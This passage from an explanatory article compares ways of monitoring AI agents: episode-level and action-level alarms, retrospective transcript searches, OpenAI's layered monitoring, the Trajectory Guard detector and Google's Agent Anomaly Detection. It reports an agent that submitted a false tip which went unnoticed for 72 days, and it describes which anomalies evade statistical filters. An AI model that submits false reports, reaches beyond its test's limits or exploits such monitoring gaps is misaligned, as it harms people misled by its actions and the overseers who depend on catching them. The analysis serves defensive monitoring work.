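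The size of the alarm unit explains almost none of this delay. The tip went undetected for 72 days. Even if the test run had continued for an hour after the submission, waiting for it to end would account for less than a thousandth of that time. The rest of the delay occurred because the record was in the logs but nobody recognized the problem.

A monitor that flagged single actions would have been just as late if it had first run on September 28. Flagging the whole episode within half an hour would have let Anthropic warn the police that night, though only a check before the submission could have stopped the tip from arriving. Reviewing sooner and flagging smaller units solve different problems. A company that switched from flagging episodes to flagging actions but still read the logs two months later would gain very little time.

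Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This prevents similar submissions without detecting them, but it also rules out harmless tests that need the live internet.

### Searching old episodes again

Unlike live monitoring, late review lets a company search stored episodes for a problem that nobody had thought of when they were recorded. The Next Web reports that Anthropic did this for its cybersecurity incidents, searching about 481 million transcripts in two stages for models that had reached the open internet during tests.

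At this scale, even a very accurate monitor needs a second check. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per transcript would produce about 48,000 false alarms in a single pass over 481 million transcripts. If the second check cleared 99% of them, about 480 would remain for people to read.

Such a search can't undo what the agents did, but it can show how often a problem occurred and supply real cases for testing the live monitor. It works only if the company has kept complete records, including tool results. If a log contained the tool names but not the text the agent submitted, a reviewer could see that Claude had filled in a form, but not that the account was false.

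### OpenAI's move toward earlier intervention

In March, OpenAI hoped that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before agents carried them out, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. By October it had reorganized the system into layers. OpenAI lists them as follows:

- activation probes
- a model-based reviewer
- an investigative agent
- an automated investigation
- a response by people

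The stated aim is to let people intervene before an incident gets worse. This requires earlier alarms than a review of finished work does, though the first bad action may still go through. If an agent is copying files to an outside server one by one, an alarm after the third can protect the rest, but an alarm after a single upload of all the files comes too late.

Blocking requires a different tool from monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed blocking safeguards separately from monitoring. It also listed isolated test environments and training models to behave as intended. For agents used inside the company, its outline still emphasizes alignment tests and close monitoring of behavior.

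Running the March monitor before every action would be hard. Nobody has to wait for a review of a finished episode, but if each review takes a minute, reviewing every action in a 50-action episode before it runs would add 50 minutes of waiting. The monitor would also have to wrongly flag no more than about one normal action in 500,000 to keep false alarms at 0.01% of episodes.

### Summarizing an episode in numbers

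Smaller and faster monitors can also judge whole episodes if they first compress each one into a short list of numbers, but how well this works depends heavily on the compression method. Advani tried several methods before arriving at Trajectory Guard, published in January 2026.

The simplest method averages the steps' *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent each step's meaning. Its best F1 was 0.69, only a little higher than a monitor would get by flagging every run. The main test had 1,000 normal runs and 836 anomalous ones, so flagging them all would give an F1 of about 0.63.

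The false-alarm rates in the next table are calculated from the published precision and recall. All rates are per run. The bottom four rows show general language models that evaluate each run in text form.

| Monitor | Anomalous runs found | Normal runs flagged | F1 | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, variational autoencoder | 57% | 8% | 0.69 | – |
| Averages, one-class SVM | 71% | 73% | 0.55 | – |
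| Averages, isolation forest | 70% | 78% | 0.53 | under 1 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 5% | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 98% | 6% | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 10% | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 23% | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 82% | 17% | 0.81 | 892 ms |

On these averages, the one-class SVM and the isolation forest, two common methods for finding outliers, did no better than chance and flagged normal runs slightly more often than anomalous ones. The variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct normal examples, did better than chance but missed 43% of the anomalies, probably because of dilution.

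### Comparing the episode with the request

Averages also leave out the user's request. Advani's next method trained a model to give each request and its matching run similar embeddings, which raised the F1 to about 0.82. But the method transferred badly between data sets with different formats, and it ignored the order of the steps.

Trajectory Guard combines this comparison with a model of sequences. One part of the network converts the request into 128 numbers. Another reads the steps in order, updates a summary after each one, and also ends with 128 numbers. A third part tries to reconstruct the original steps from that summary. Training minimizes

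loss = comparison loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss.

The comparison loss for a request is

max(0, *d*(own run) − *d*(other run) + 1),

where *d* is the distance between the request's numbers and those of a run. The other run belongs to a different request. If the distances are 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the two runs further apart. If they are 0.4 and 1.6, the loss is zero, because the other run is already far enough away.

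The reconstruction loss measures how much the rebuilt steps differ from the real ones. Since the network trains only on normal runs, it should reconstruct familiar sequences well and strange ones badly. A run can look anomalous because its steps don't fit the request or don't fit together.

Both training goals were necessary. The network reached an F1 of 0.92 on the validation data with both, compared with 0.82 with the comparison alone and 0.75 with reconstruction alone. Reading the steps in order evidently wasn't enough to improve on the earlier method, because the version trained only on the comparison also read them in order and did no better.

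### Trajectory Guard's accuracy and speed

Trajectory Guard's final F1 was 0.88 on customer-service and similar business tasks, whose steps are short commands in ordinary language, and 0.94 on structured tool calls. Gemini Flash 1.5 was more accurate overall, with nearly the same false-alarm rate, but took almost 19 times as long. The times for Gemini, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek were measured through online services, so they also depend on the connection and the provider. Phi-3-mini took 27 times as long as Trajectory Guard, even though it ran on a faster GPU. On a CPU, Trajectory Guard needs 161 milliseconds.

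Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security test and 92% of the 184 failures in Who&When. Neither evaluation included normal runs, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these results.

A false-alarm rate of 5% per run is too high for most companies to have people check every alarm. If one run in 1,000 were bad, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct. The monitor could be more useful as a filter that passes only about one run in 20 to a slower model, although it misses 9% of anomalies.

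The alarm also applies only to the run as a whole, so it doesn't show exactly where the error occurred, as TrajAD is meant to. The reconstruction might help, because the network rebuilds the steps one by one and a reviewer could start with the step it rebuilt worst. But Advani measured only whether the monitor flagged the right runs.

The monitor's speed is useful if an agent writes a complete plan before acting, because checking the whole run then takes only 32 milliseconds and happens before the agent does anything. Most coding agents choose each action after reading the result of the last one, so the full list of steps exists only at the end, when a fast answer can no longer prevent anything in that run.

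### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google sells episode monitoring to other companies. Its Agent Anomaly Detection, which entered private preview in September 2026, flags anomalous *sessions* of agents that run on Google's cloud platform. A session may contain several assignments, so it can be larger than an episode.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Simple statistical and machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions from the logs. A reasoning model then examines those sessions and explains its verdict. The most detailed layer analyzes individual tool calls and their inputs. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the first layer scans all traffic and the reasoning model examines only what the first layer flags, to balance speed, cost and coverage.

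The system looks for unsafe tool use, abuse of access rights, agents that abandon their assigned role, errors that spread from one step to the next, and runaway use of computing resources. A separate product, Agent Threat Detection, handles known attack patterns, such as connections to malicious internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

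Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that can list a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool with a new starting point until it has retrieved the entire catalog, which takes 50 calls for 5,000 items. No call causes an error or breaks an explicit rule, so a monitor that scored each one without context would flag none of them. The session as a whole is unusual, though it could be a legitimate export.

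A statistical filter can easily detect this kind of repetition. The twelve goodwill credits would probably stand out too. A single transfer of the wrong customer's landline would not, because the session would contain the usual number of ordinary calls. If the filter misses the transfer, the reasoning model never examines it.

An alarm that covers a whole session can still show the reviewer where to look within it. In the format that Google Cloud documents, each finding gives the session a single confidence score between 0 and 1 and refers to the detectors that responded and the relevant calls. It also includes a severity level and recommended actions.

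Google plans to let customers describe anomalies in plain language, combine those descriptions with fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. A company could then count how many old sessions a new rule would have flagged before the rule starts raising alarms. The documentation gives no error rates for the built-in detectors, so customers would also have to measure those detectors' error rates on their own sessions.

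The analysis runs separately from the agent and doesn't slow it down. Google calls the results "near real-time" but doesn't promise a specific delay. This can be fast enough for an agent stuck in a loop, because stopping it sooner prevents further waste. But a deletion or a form submission is complete before the analysis begins.
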